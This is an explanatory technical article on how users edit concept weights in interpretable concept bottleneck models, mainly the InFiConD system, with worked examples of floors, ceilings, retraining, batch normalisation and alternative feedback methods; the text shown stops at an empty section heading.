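# Concept-level user edits as training constraints: how people retrain interpretable models without code, and what can go wrong

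## What does it mean to edit a concept's influence on a model?

A concept edit is a person's request that a machine-learning model give a named property of its inputs more, less, or no weight in its predictions. The property might be "wheel" in a model that finds bicycles in photographs, or "bone spur" in one that grades arthritis from x-rays. The person usually clicks the property's name in a list, and software changes the model accordingly. This works only if the model computes its predictions from properties that people can name. Most of the research concerns one family of such models, concept bottleneck models.

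In *InterVLS*, Huang, He and colleagues (2023) built a model of this kind that decides whether a photograph contains a TV monitor, and ranked the properties that count towards a yes. "Television stand" came thirteenth, with a weight of 0.115, and "CRT screen", the glass-tube display of older sets, had a weight of 0.165. Both ranked below "bookcase". Most people would want them ranked above it, because a stand or a screen is evidence of a monitor, while a bookcase is furniture that is often in the same room.

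### Concepts, scores and the bottleneck

A concept is a property that a person can name and that the model uses as an intermediate input. A concept score measures how strongly the concept is present in an input. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained their models to produce scores from human labels of ten clinical features in knee x-rays, and of 112 attributes, such as wing colour, in 11,788 photographs of birds. Labels like these are expensive, so many later systems use CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same numerical space, so that software can measure how close a picture is to a word. The monitor detector works this way. It cuts a photograph into segments, compares each segment with 584 concept words, and keeps the highest similarity for each word. It sets negative values to zero, so the scores run from 0 to 1.

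A concept bottleneck model first turns the input x into concept scores g(x), then predicts the answer f(g(x)) from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues revived this design from 2009 work that ordinary neural networks had since overtaken in accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design helps a clinician who uses a model to detect melanoma. She can check whether the skin shows the streaks that the model reports and whether streaks push the prediction towards melanoma, as they should, and a model can pass either check while failing the other.

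Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) note in *CBM-Bench* that the final step f is usually simple, often linear and sparse (most of its weights are at or near zero). Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for the birds, but for the knees they used a small three-layer network, in which no single number measures the influence of "bone spur".

### Reading a weight as influence

With a linear final step, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take three of the 584 concepts:

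z = w₁ × (television stand) + w₂ × (CRT screen) + w₃ × (bookcase) + b

Each bracket holds the concept's score for the photograph, each w is that concept's weight, and b is a constant that sets how much evidence a detection requires. If z is above zero, the answer is "monitor". The weights 0.115 and 0.165 are real. The bookcase weight of 0.20, the b value of −0.20, and the scores below are made up for illustration.

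| Photograph | Television stand | CRT screen | Bookcase | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor on a stand | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.011 | monitor |
| B: wall of books, no monitor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | monitor (wrong) |
| C: monitor, stand half hidden by a chair | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.058 | no monitor (wrong) |

For photograph A, the sum is 0.092 + 0.099 + 0.020 − 0.20 = 0.011. The sum for photograph B is almost the same, and the bookcase alone contributes 0.18 to it.

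A weight is the amount by which the outcome changes when one score goes up by one unit and the other scores stay the same. Molnar's *Interpretation* gives this textbook reading for linear models generally, and it is why people treat the weight as the concept's influence. The weight is the same for every photograph, so it describes the model rather than any single case. A concept's contribution in a given photograph is its weight times its score, so a large weight on "bookcase" adds very little in a room without books. A concept can also have a large weight but explain almost none of the difference in outcomes between photographs, if its score hardly varies.

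Influence in this sense describes how the model calculates its prediction, and it needn't match any cause in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could accompany arthritis without causing it, though a model can still use it to predict arthritis well. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) add in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that concepts interact, so the weights may not show a concept's causal effect.

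A concept's score may also not measure what its name suggests. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes how a score for "curved beak" could track signs of the bird's species elsewhere in the picture, in which case the final step learns to use the score as evidence of species. Alshami and colleagues found that models with accurate concepts and accurate predictions can still base their scores on the wrong part of the image. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the scores with written captions because they worry that the scores carry stray information. The weight on "bookcase" is therefore the influence of whatever the bookcase score responds to, which may not be bookcases.

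### Counting the errors

Photograph B is a false positive because the detector reports a monitor that isn't there. Photograph C is a false negative because the detector misses a real monitor. Precision is the share of reported monitors that are real, and recall is the share of real monitors that the detector reports. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low when either is low. On these three photographs, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

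Average precision does not depend on the cut-off at zero. To compute it, one ranks the photographs by z and averages the precision at each rank where a real monitor appears. The order here is A, B, C. Precision is 1 at A and two thirds at C, so average precision is 0.83. Huang and colleagues' interface sorts classes by this measure unless the user picks another.

### Correcting a score for one case

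A test-time intervention replaces a concept score for one input and leaves the model unchanged. In photograph C, a person can see a stand behind the chair. She changes its score from 0.2 to 0.8, z rises to 0.011, and the detector reports the monitor. Koh and colleagues had a medical use in mind, in which a radiologist notices that the model scored an image artefact as a bone spur, corrects the score, and gets a new grade. She wouldn't simply overrule the grade because, as Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, doctors work case by case, and someone who can judge each finding may not know how the findings combine. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that when the scores come from CLIP, the user has to supply a number where a yes or no would be more natural. It isn't obvious what score to give a half-hidden stand.

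She has nothing to correct in Photograph B, because the bookcase is there and 0.9 is a fair score for it. Entering zero would give the right answer but misdescribe the photograph, and the detector would still give a high score to the next wall of books. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) make this objection to test-time corrections in general. They argue that such corrections address surface errors, while the underlying flaw returns with new inputs.

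### Overwriting a weight by hand

In photograph B, the weight is wrong. Changing it affects every later prediction, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this a global edit and the correction of a single case a local one. Users were editing weights before concept bottleneck models existed. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter whose users raised or lowered the weights of individual words.

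The crudest edit sets a concept's weight to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this in ten situations where the training photographs paired an object with a misleading concept. In one, every table in the training photographs appeared with a dog, but no table in the test photographs did. Setting the misleading concept's weight to zero raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. When they also scaled up the remaining weights to keep the total unchanged, accuracy reached 75.0%. Further training on photographs from the test conditions, which a user often wouldn't have, gave 85.9%.

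The monitor detector shows why the scaling matters. Setting "bookcase" to zero lowers z for photograph B, the wall of books, to −0.172, so the detector correctly rejects it. But photograph A loses the 0.020 that "bookcase" contributed and falls to −0.009, and photograph C falls to −0.078. The detector therefore misses both real monitors, and F1 drops from 0.5 to 0. Average precision rises from 0.83 to 1 because both monitors now rank above the wall of books, so anyone checking only that figure would think the edit had worked. Multiplying the two remaining weights by 1.71 restores the old total, and the detector then classifies all three photographs correctly.

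### Retraining under a constraint

Training is an automatic search for the weights that best fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, that starts from an existing model. A training constraint is a limit or penalty imposed on this search. Suppose the user asks for less "bookcase" and more "television stand". The software might cap the bookcase weight at 0.10, require a stand weight of at least 0.15, and then fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning could then produce weights of 0.15 for the stand, 0.28 for the CRT screen and 0.10 for the bookcase, which classify all three photographs correctly.

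The weight of "CRT screen" rose from 0.165 to 0.28 during retraining, although nobody had asked for that change. Retraining is attractive because the other weights can make up for what an edit removed. This can also cause problems, because the replacement may be a concept that tends to occur with the one the user limited. InFiConD (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026, *INFICOND*), the successor to the 2023 system, uses such limits because, the paper argues, changing a weight alone achieves little in a model whose training has already converged. Skirzyński and colleagues also mention the general idea that experts can write what they know into the final step as constraints.

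In a scenario in the 2023 paper, a fictional engineer edits the monitor detector. He uptunes four concepts (asks for them to have more influence), including "television stand" and "CRT screen". The false negative rate falls by 2.04 percentage points and the false positive rate rises by 1.02. He then downtunes "bookcase" and "mezzanine" and uptunes the first four again, and the false positive rate falls by 1.49 points. Since he changed six concepts in the second round, the drop can't be attributed to "bookcase" alone.

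His edits apply to a student model produced by distillation, which *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines as training a compact model on the predictions of a larger, more complex teacher. The teacher here is Q2L, an image classifier whose workings are hard to explain, and the student is a set of linear models, one per class. Editing "bookcase" changes the student but not Q2L. The student's weights also explain Q2L only to the extent that the student imitates it successfully. For monitors, the student started about 2 points behind Q2L in average precision, but for dogs it scored 90.72% against Q2L's 99.94%, so its dog weights are a less reliable guide to what drives Q2L.

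Whether an edit seems to have helped depends on which images are used to evaluate the model. The model's weights are fit to the training set. The validation set guides choices during development, such as which edit to keep, and the test set is used only once, at the end, to judge the result. Cagliyan and colleagues hold out 10% of the training images for validation when a dataset has no official split. Laguna and colleagues fine-tune on validation data and report results on the test set. The 2023 monitor experiment lists 10,582 training images and 1,449 validation images, but no test set. If a user keeps trying edits until the validation score goes up, some of the increase may be due to chance, because each additional attempt is another opportunity for a lucky result.

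### Who the tools are for

Tools that let people make these changes without programming are called "no-code". Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the intended users as domain practitioners and applied researchers who know how a model should behave in their field but can't write the code to make it do so. For example, a furniture dealer doesn't need training in statistics to see that a bookcase is poor evidence of a television.

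One aim of such tools is to improve accuracy by adding something the user knows but the model didn't learn from the data. The other is to make the model base its predictions on the evidence its users think should count, whatever the effect on accuracy. In the 2026 user study of ten computer science graduate students, participants felt that their edits had brought the model closer to their own reasoning, even when its performance barely changed or didn't improve. They also expected the model to do better on new images, but their feeling that it agreed with them is not evidence that it would.

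An edit can fulfil one of the two hopes without the other, because a bad reason often leads to correct predictions. If most living rooms in the data contain both a television and a bookcase, the concept "bookcase" helps the model on photographs of living rooms, and removing it lowers accuracy there. Teso and colleagues describe models that score well in training by relying on watermarks and then do poorly on images without them. Enouen and Galhotra measured this trade-off on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, after a language model standing in for the user had marked the concepts to remove. Retraining with their method lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7% but raised accuracy on the group of photographs where the model did worst from 8.7% to 51.3%.

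## How does a click on a concept become a limit on retraining?

In InFiConD, clicking the uptune button beside "CRT screen" makes the software calculate a minimum for one number out of 11,680. The software then briefly retrains the model without letting that number drop below the minimum. How much the model changes depends partly on details that the papers leave out, including how the software enforces the minimum.

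### From a photograph to 584 scores

The system first cuts each photograph into segments with CLIP-S4, a variant of CLIP that produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every pixel instead of one for the whole picture. In *CLIP-S4*, He, Jamonnak and colleagues (2023) trained it to give similar vectors to pixels from the same visually coherent region, so clustering the vectors splits a picture into pieces such as a screen, a wall and a chair. The system represents each segment by the average of its pixel vectors, rescaled to length 1. Averaging also reduces noise, because CLIP's vectors for single pixels are unreliable.

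The text half of the model turns each of the 584 concept words into a vector in the same space. Huang and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between every segment and every word. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is wider. A word's score is its highest similarity to any segment. If "CRT screen" has a similarity of 0.6 to the screen, 0.05 to the wall and −0.1 to the chair, its score is 0.6.

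Because only the best match counts, a room with ten bookcases may score no higher for "bookcase" than a room with one. Scores may also be lower than expected. In CLIP's shared space, He and colleagues found a "huge gap" between text vectors and image vectors, so they represented known classes by averages of matching image segments instead of by text. InFiConD compares segments with the text vectors directly, so even a clear picture of a CRT screen may score well below 1. A given weight then adds less to the prediction than it would if the score were near 1.

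The software calculates the 584 scores once for each photograph and stores them. Retraining uses these stored scores instead of the pixels, so it is fast enough for a user to wait for the result.

### Learning from the teacher's answers

The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection with 20 object classes. Each class has its own linear student with 584 weights, for a total of 11,680. Because the students are separate, downtuning "bookcase" for monitors does not change its weight for sofas. A user who distrusts a concept for every class has to edit it class by class, and Huang and colleagues leave edits across several classes to future work.

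Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss:

L = BCE(student, teacher) + 0.0001 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₅₈₄|)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a measure of how far the student's probability s is from the teacher's probability t:

BCE = −[t × log s + (1 − t) × log(1 − s)]

The student converts its weighted sum z into a probability, s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In photograph C from the earlier example, where a chair half hides the television stand, z was −0.058, so s is 0.486. If the teacher gives a probability of 0.9, the BCE is 0.717. It would fall to its minimum, 0.325, if the student also gave 0.9.

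This formula contains no human labels. The student learns to reproduce Q2L's outputs even on photographs where Q2L is wrong, and retraining after an edit uses the same target. The user's judgement therefore affects retraining only through the limits on the weights and their starting values.

The second part of the loss is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each weight. A weight of 0.165 adds only 0.0000165 to the loss, but the penalty is still enough to hold a weight near zero if moving it away would improve the fit by less than 0.0001 per unit of weight. Huang and colleagues wanted a few concepts to dominate each class so that people could read the list. For the class "person", the top three concepts they reported in 2023 were "trouser" at 1.2, "hair" at 1.1 and "helmet" at 0.95.

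*GD doesn't make the cut* (Kumar, 2024) showed that plain gradient methods don't produce the many exactly zero weights that an L1 penalty gives in theory, even for the simplest linear model. The slope of |w| is just as steep close to zero as far away, so a weight keeps stepping back and forth across zero. The unused concepts in a student trained this way are likely to have tiny weights of either sign, which affects what an uptune does to them.

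### What the edit changes

Uptuning a concept sets a floor on its weight, which was 1.1 times the original weight in the 2023 system, and downtuning sets a ceiling, which was 0.9 times the original. "CRT screen" has a weight of 0.165, so uptuning it sets a floor of 0.165 × 1.1 = 0.1815. "Television stand", at 0.115, gets a floor of 0.1265. If "bookcase" has a weight of 0.20, as in the made-up example, downtuning it sets a ceiling of 0.18.

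The 2026 paper calls the factor x and makes it adjustable in a configuration file, but doesn't report the value used in its user study. Someone who can't program may never open that file. They would then choose only the direction of each edit, and whoever installed the system would have chosen the size.

After the user submits a batch of edits, the software sets the edited weights to their adjusted values and starts training from there. The loss and the teacher stay the same. The first training takes ten epochs (passes through the training photographs) and about 30 seconds. Retraining takes fewer epochs, but the papers don't give the number.

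Each limit works in only one direction. With a floor of 0.1815, training can still raise the weight of "CRT screen" to 0.4. With a ceiling of 0.18, it can lower the weight of "bookcase" to 0.05, or to −0.3, which would make a bookcase evidence against a monitor. The published rule allows a negative weight, which might surprise a user who asked for bookcases to matter less.

### Why not just overwrite the weight?

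Huang and colleagues argue that overwriting, though simpler, would achieve little because the student has reached a local minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss.

Raising the weight on "CRT screen" by one tenth, from 0.165 to 0.1815, adds 0.0165 × 0.6, or about 0.01, to z for photograph C. That raises z from −0.058 to −0.048, so the detector still misses the monitor. A change this small can reclassify only photographs that were already within about 0.01 of the cut-off. Overwriting a weight by hand can still work if the change is larger. Setting this one to 0.285 would bring z for photograph C above zero, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved accuracy by setting misleading weights to zero without retraining.

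A better reason to use a limit is that further training would otherwise undo the edit. If 0.165 is the value that best fits the teacher, training that starts at 0.1815 with no floor will move the weight back towards 0.165.

Batch normalisation aside, the loss here is convex, so its graph is a single bowl with no separate dips where training could get stuck. Suppose the first training reached the bottom of the bowl, with the "CRT screen" weight at 0.165. If the user's only edit is to set a floor of 0.1815 and retraining runs to completion, the weight will end at exactly 0.1815, because the lowest point still allowed is on the floor. Overwriting the weight would give the same value. The two methods differ only in the other 583 weights, which retraining can adjust. The student would also fit the teacher slightly worse on the training photographs than before, because the limit excludes the best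 fit. Any gain in accuracy would have to come from elsewhere, such as photographs the teacher gets wrong.

Retraining probably doesn't run to completion, though. With 10,582 training photographs in batches of 2,084, an epoch contains five or six updates, so even the initial ten epochs make only fifty or sixty. The procedure that makes the updates is Adam, with a learning rate of 0.2. According to *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced it, the learning rate roughly caps how far any weight can move in one update. The size of each step is

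0.2 × (running average of the slope) / √(running average of the squared slope)

On the first update both averages contain a single slope, so the fraction is 1 or −1 and every weight moves by the full 0.2, however small its slope. Later steps shrink as the slopes start to change sign from one update to the next.

The papers don't specify whether the software restarts Adam for each edit or lowers the learning rate for retraining. If it restarts Adam at a learning rate of 0.2, the first update moves the weight for "CRT screen" from 0.1815 either up to about 0.38 or down to its floor. The edit itself had moved the weight by only 0.0165, less than a tenth of the learning rate. Every other weight in the student would move by about 0.2, including those for concepts the user never touched. Under these settings, a user who uptunes a weight by a factor of 1.1 has little idea where it will end up.

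### Are the limits soft or hard?

Huang and colleagues call their floors and ceilings "soft constraints", in contrast to a "hard constraint", which fixes a weight at a new value. In optimisation, a hard constraint usually means one that a solution must satisfy, and a soft constraint means one that it may violate with a penalty. By that usage the floors and ceilings are hard, since the 2026 paper also guarantees that weights never cross them. They are soft only in that a weight may settle anywhere on the permitted side.

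None of the papers names the method that keeps the guarantee. The simplest candidate is projection, which moves a weight that has crossed its limit to the nearest permitted value. For a floor of 0.1815 the rule is

w ← max(w, 0.1815)

If an update lowers the "CRT screen" weight to 0.150, projection returns it to 0.1815 before the next update. *Layer weight constraints*, a documentation page for the neural-network library Keras, describes constraints of this kind, which run after each update. If the software clipped the weight only once, at the end of training, the other weights would have adapted to 0.150 instead of the final value.

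*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, mentions projection as one of several methods that exploit a problem's structure, but adds that deep networks often lack the necessary structure. A bound on a single weight has that structure, because finding the nearest permitted value takes one comparison.

Another of these methods is reparameterisation, which rewrites the weight so that it can't break the limit. For example, the software could define w as 0.1815 + u² and train u instead, since a square is never negative. Unlike projection, this would work badly with InFiConD, because InFiConD starts an edited weight at its adjusted value. At w = 0.1815, u is 0 and the slope of u² is also 0, so gradient training would never move the weight off its floor.

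Keras also offers a truly soft version for the overall size of a group of weights, with a "rate" setting that moves them only part of the way towards the permitted range after each update. The same idea applied to a single weight at a rate of 0.5 would raise it from 0.150 to 0.166, which is still below the floor. The weight could then stay below the floor for as long as the evidence in the data was strong enough, and the user's request would count as a preference. InFiConD's guarantee rules out this soft version.

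### Clicking twice, and changing one's mind

Users can edit in several rounds, and the software keeps the limits from earlier rounds in force. Otherwise a user who fixed "CRT screen" in the first round could lose the fix while working on "bookcase" in the second.

The effect of a second click on the same concept is unclear. In both versions of the paper, the factor multiplies the "original" weight, which could mean the weight after the first distillation or the weight at the start of the current round. On the first reading, the floor for "CRT screen" stays at 0.1815 however often the user clicks. On the second, the limits compound, so if the weight sits on its floor each time, the successive floors are 0.1815, 0.200, 0.220 and so on. Doubling the weight then takes eight edits, which multiply it by 2.14, since seven multiply it by only 1.95. Halving a weight takes seven downtunes, because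 0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48.

The usage scenario in the 2026 appendix suggests that Huang and colleagues expected repeated clicks to compound. Their fictional user downtunes "bookcase" in two successive rounds, and the student improves a little after the second. If the clicks compound, a starting weight of 0.20 would be capped at 0.18 and then at 0.162; otherwise, the second request would repeat a limit already in force. The improvement doesn't show which happened, because each round also adds training, which could improve the student's results without any new limit.

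The compounding reading is still ambiguous, because the next floor could be based on either the current weight or the old floor. Suppose that after the first uptune, training raises "CRT screen" to 0.28, well above its floor. The next floor could be 1.1 times the current weight, which is 0.308, or 1.1 times the old floor, which is about 0.200. A floor of 0.308 forces the weight up again, while a floor of 0.200 has no immediate effect because the weight is already above it.

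Reversing an edit is harder than repeating it. If a user uptunes "CRT screen" and later downtunes it, a system that keeps every earlier limit has to satisfy both. The uptune sets a floor of 0.1815. The downtune sets a ceiling of 0.1485 if the software multiplies the first weight, or 0.163 if it multiplies a current weight of 0.1815. Both ceilings are below the floor, so no weight can meet both limits. Software that projects onto one limit and then the other would end up meeting only the one it applied last, perhaps without reporting a conflict. It would be sensible to let the newer request replace the older one, and InFiConD may do this, but the papers don't describe it. This is an ordinary case. In the 2023 scenario, the fictional engineer lowers "wheel" for bicycles and then adjusts it again in the next round, in a direction that the paper doesn't give.

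### Weights at zero and below

The rule also gives odd results for weights that aren't clearly positive. Huang and colleagues don't discuss these cases, and the analysis below is based on the published rule, not on observed behaviour.

If a concept's weight is exactly 0, uptuning it sets a floor of 0 × 1.1 = 0. This floor stops the weight from becoming negative but doesn't raise it. Retraining might still raise it for other reasons, as it might have without the click. Uptuning also does little for a weight close to 0. From 0.001, the first uptune sets a floor of 0.0011, and with compounding it would take 49 edits to reach 0.1. Small weights will be common because the L1 penalty is meant to make most weights small. These are also the cases where a user can contribute most, because she knows that a concept matters and the model gives it little or no weight.

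A weight of −0.2 makes a concept evidence against the class. The papers quote only positive weights, but nothing in the loss rules out negative ones, and a linear model would naturally use them for concepts that rarely appear with the object. Uptuning this weight sets a floor of −0.22, which it already satisfies, so retraining could still lower it. Downtuning sets a ceiling of −0.18, which the weight also satisfies, so retraining could still raise it.

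The rule also fails if "more influence" means a larger effect in either direction, so that the user wanted the weight to move from −0.2 to −0.22. To make a negative weight stronger, the software would need to stop it from rising above −0.22, but the floor stops it from falling below −0.22. Setting the starting value to −0.22 would briefly give the user the stronger effect, but training could then undo it.

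An additive step avoids the problem of sign. Instead of multiplying, the software adds or subtracts a fixed amount, here 0.02:

| Weight before the edit | Uptune, × 1.1 | Downtune, × 0.9 | Uptune, + 0.02 | Downtune, − 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.165 | at least 0.1815 | at most 0.1485 | at least 0.185 | at most 0.145 |
| 0.001 | at least 0.0011 | at most 0.0009 | at least 0.021 | at most −0.019 |
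| 0 | at least 0 | at most 0 | at least 0.02 | at most −0.02 |
| −0.2 | at least −0.22 | at most −0.18 | at least −0.18 | at most −0.22 |

With addition, uptuning always requires the concept to count more towards a yes and downtuning always requires it to count less, but the amount is hard to choose. A step of 0.02 changes "trouser" at 1.2 by less than 2%, which is barely noticeable, but it is twenty times a weight of 0.001. Downtuning a concept near zero also forces it to become evidence against the class, which goes beyond a request to ignore it. A designer could set the step to 0.02 or a tenth of the weight's size, whichever is larger, and make downtuning stop at zero. The interface could also let the user choose whether "less" means "ignore bookcases" or "treat bookcases as a bad sign", since the two call for different limits.

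Users are less likely to encounter some of these cases because the interface lists the ten most influential concepts for a class by default, and multiplication works reasonably well on those. But users can also sort the list by the difference between a concept's scores on correct and incorrect predictions, which could bring up concepts with weights near or below zero.

### What batch normalisation does to a fixed bound

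A floor of 0.1815 has a fixed meaning only if a weight of 0.1815 always has the same effect on the prediction. This may not hold in InFiConD, because Huang and colleagues use batch normalisation during training, which shifts and rescales numbers inside a model so that they have an average of 0 and a standard spread within each batch of photographs. In their papers, they say that it stabilises training but don't say where in the student they put it.

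Suppose it comes after the weighted sum. The student then calculates

output = γ × (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of z over the batch, and γ and β are two further numbers that the model learns. If every weight grows by 10%, then z − μ and σ both grow by 10% as well, and the output doesn't change. This is the property that van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, used to show that a penalty on the size of weights loses its normal effect in normalised networks.

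The same property undermines a floor. Suppose the weights of "television stand", "CRT screen" and "bookcase" are 0.115, 0.165 and 0.20, and the user uptunes "CRT screen". Multiplying all the weights by 1.1 gives 0.1265, 0.1815 and 0.22, which respects the floor and leaves every prediction unchanged. Only the L1 penalty discourages this, and at 0.0001 it is small. For a downtune, multiplying all the weights by 0.9 satisfies the ceiling, leaves the predictions unchanged and reduces the penalty. Training may not find these solutions, but the limit doesn't exclude them, and the screen would show that the weight had changed as requested.

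Normalisation might instead come before the weighted sum and rescale each concept's scores separately. A weight would then measure the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a score, not a one-unit change. A weight of 0.165 would equal 1.65 on the original scale for a concept whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 8.25 for a rarer concept with a standard deviation of 0.02. Comparing the weights of "CRT screen" and "bookcase" would therefore mean something different from what it means in a plain linear model. If the normalisation also learned a multiplier for each concept, as it commonly does, the multiplier could shrink by a factor of 1.1 while the weight grew by the same factor, and the edit would again change nothing.

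One remedy is to place the limit on a concept's true weight, with the normalisation included. After training, μ and σ are fixed, so the normalisation can be folded into the weights to give an ordinary linear model. When normalisation comes after the sum, a concept's true weight is γw/σ. If σ is 0.05 and γ is 1, the true weight of "CRT screen" is 0.165/0.05 = 3.3. In the empty edit above, w rises to 0.1815 and σ to 0.055, so the true weight is still 3.3. A limit on γw/σ would require a rise to 3.63, which rescaling the raw weights could not produce. Van Laarhoven proposes rescaling the weights to a total length of 1 after every update, for reasons to do with learning rates. This would also stop the weights from growing together, but γ would have to stay fixed as well, or it could still change the size of every concept's effect at once. With only 584 inputs and one layer, it might be simplest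 to leave out batch normalisation when retraining after an edit.

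## What other ways are there to turn a user's judgement into training?

Few systems that retrain a model on user feedback put limits on its weights. Of the 22 methods in Teso and colleagues' overview, ten add a penalty to the loss, six change the training data, and one imposes a hard constraint. The remaining five overwrite parameters, add classifiers or adjust the finished model's outputs. Designers have these options because "rely less on bookcase" doesn't specify what should change. It could mean the weight on the bookcase concept, the predictions for rooms with bookcases, or the examples the model learns from.

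### Ranking concepts

A user may not know what the bookcase weight should be but still be sure that it should be lower than the weight of "television stand". Small, Wallace and colleagues (2011), in *The Constrained Weight Space SVM*, built a text classifier that learns from such comparisons. A physician looking for abstracts about whether beta-blockers cause deaths after a heart attack might rank "β-blocker" above "humans" as a sign of relevance, and list "rats" as a sign of irrelevance.

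The classifier is a support vector machine, a linear model that tries to keep two classes a set distance apart. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C₁ × (training errors) − C₂ × (sum of the margins ρ)

Each ranked pair has its own margin, which can't exceed the gap between the two weights. For the monitor detector, the rule would be

w(television stand) − w(bookcase) ≥ ρ

With the example weights of 0.115 and 0.20, the margin ρ can be at most −0.085. The published formula allows negative margins, so it rewards the requested order without forcing it. The reward is C₂ times the margin, and it pushes the two weights apart equally hard before and after they swap places. They stop moving apart when the rest of the formula outweighs the reward or a weight reaches an outer limit, which Small and colleagues set at twice the most extreme weights of an ordinary support vector machine. If the physician ranks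 two words the wrong way round, enough labelled abstracts can reverse the order.

Adding the condition ρ ≥ 0 would guarantee the ranking. It would also avoid the loophole that batch normalisation may create in InFiConD's lower and upper limits, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

Small and colleagues tested the method on 4,748 abstracts about proton beam therapy. A clinician had supplied 70 terms that suggest relevance, grouped into six ranks, and 11 that suggest irrelevance, grouped into three. The classifier that used these ranked terms beat an ordinary support vector machine, especially when it had few labelled abstracts to learn from.

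### Penalising sensitivity to a concept

Ranking weights requires a model with one weight per concept. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a penalty that works on any model trained by following slopes, including deep networks. The user marks the inputs that shouldn't matter in each training example, and the loss becomes

cross-entropy + λ × Σ (slope of the log-probabilities with respect to each marked input)²

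plus the usual small penalty on large weights. The slope measures how much the output would change if the marked input changed slightly. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the slopes of irrelevant inputs and not to raise those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be. The method can therefore express a downtune but not an uptune.

They tested it on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. Their network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When they penalised the slopes inside the squares, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

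Validation accuracy is a poor guide to choosing λ if the validation images contain the same misleading squares, because a model that uses the squares will score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. Setting λ ten times too high or too low made little difference, but at much higher values the labels had little effect on training and the network did no better than guessing.

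In a linear yes-or-no model such as the monitor detector, the penalty is weakest on the photographs the model is least sure about. If w is the bookcase weight and s is the predicted probability of a monitor, the slope of the summed log-probabilities is w(1 − 2s), so the penalty for one photograph is λw²(1 − 2s)². For photograph B, the wall of books that the detector mistook for a monitor, s is 0.502 and the penalty is almost zero. For a photograph with s at 0.9, it would be 0.64λw². The borderline mistake that prompted the request therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, which comes mainly from photographs on which the detector is confident. For a model this simple, a penalty of λw² on the bookcase weight would be easier and would avoid this problem.

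Users can't express some objections by marking parts of an image. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) generated scenes in which every example of one class contained a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training scenes, the cube was always grey. Marking the cube as relevant doesn't specify that a network should use its shape and ignore its colour. In their tests, marking the relevant objects raised an ordinary image network's accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.8%.

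Stammer and colleagues' own model first converts a scene into a table of objects and attributes, so a penalty can apply to "grey" itself. A single rule, that grey should never matter for any class, raised test accuracy on the class with the grey cubes from 53.0% to 83.5%. But accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are the same size, the other two must have lost an average of about 13 points, even though grey was irrelevant to them too. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact loss is uncertain. Human error can't explain the loss, because the user was simulated.

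### Stating what the predictions should be

In 2008, Druck, Mann and McCallum, in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, trained text classifiers without any labelled documents. Their users labelled words instead, for example by saying that "puck" indicates hockey rather than baseball. The software turns this into a target: on average, the model should give documents containing "puck" a 90% probability of being about hockey. The penalty for missing the target is

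Σ p̂ log(p̂ / p)

where p̂ is the target probability of each class, p is the model's average prediction over the documents that contain the word, and the sum runs over the classes.

To apply this to bookcases, the user would have to say what share of photographs with a bookcase also contain a monitor. Suppose she says 30% and the detector's average probability is 60%. The penalty is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4), or 0.18. It would be zero if the average were 30%. Someone would also have to choose the score at which a photograph counts as containing a bookcase.

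This target doesn't directly constrain the bookcase weight, so training could meet it by lowering that weight, by lowering the weights of concepts that often appear with bookcases, or by requiring more evidence for every detection. Druck and colleagues deliberately spread the effect across weights by adding a penalty on squared weights. If "goal" often appears in the same documents as "puck", both words end up with moderate weights. This helps when building a classifier from a few words, but a user who wants to correct one concept may not want the others to change.

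The user may also give the wrong percentage even when her complaint is right. A bookcase is poor evidence of a monitor, but if half the bookcases in the photographs are in a room with a monitor, a target of 30% teaches the detector to miss monitors. With no labelled documents in training, only the user's other labels can counteract this mistake.

Druck and colleagues found that labelling words was efficient, even though people's choices were imperfect. Three people labelled words for several two-way classification tasks, and their choices were compared with those of a deliberately strict program that had access to the true document labels. People found 96% of the words the program selected, but only 62% of the words they labelled met its standard. For telling IBM messages from Mac messages, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, compared with 77% for ten minutes of labelling documents.

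### Changing the examples

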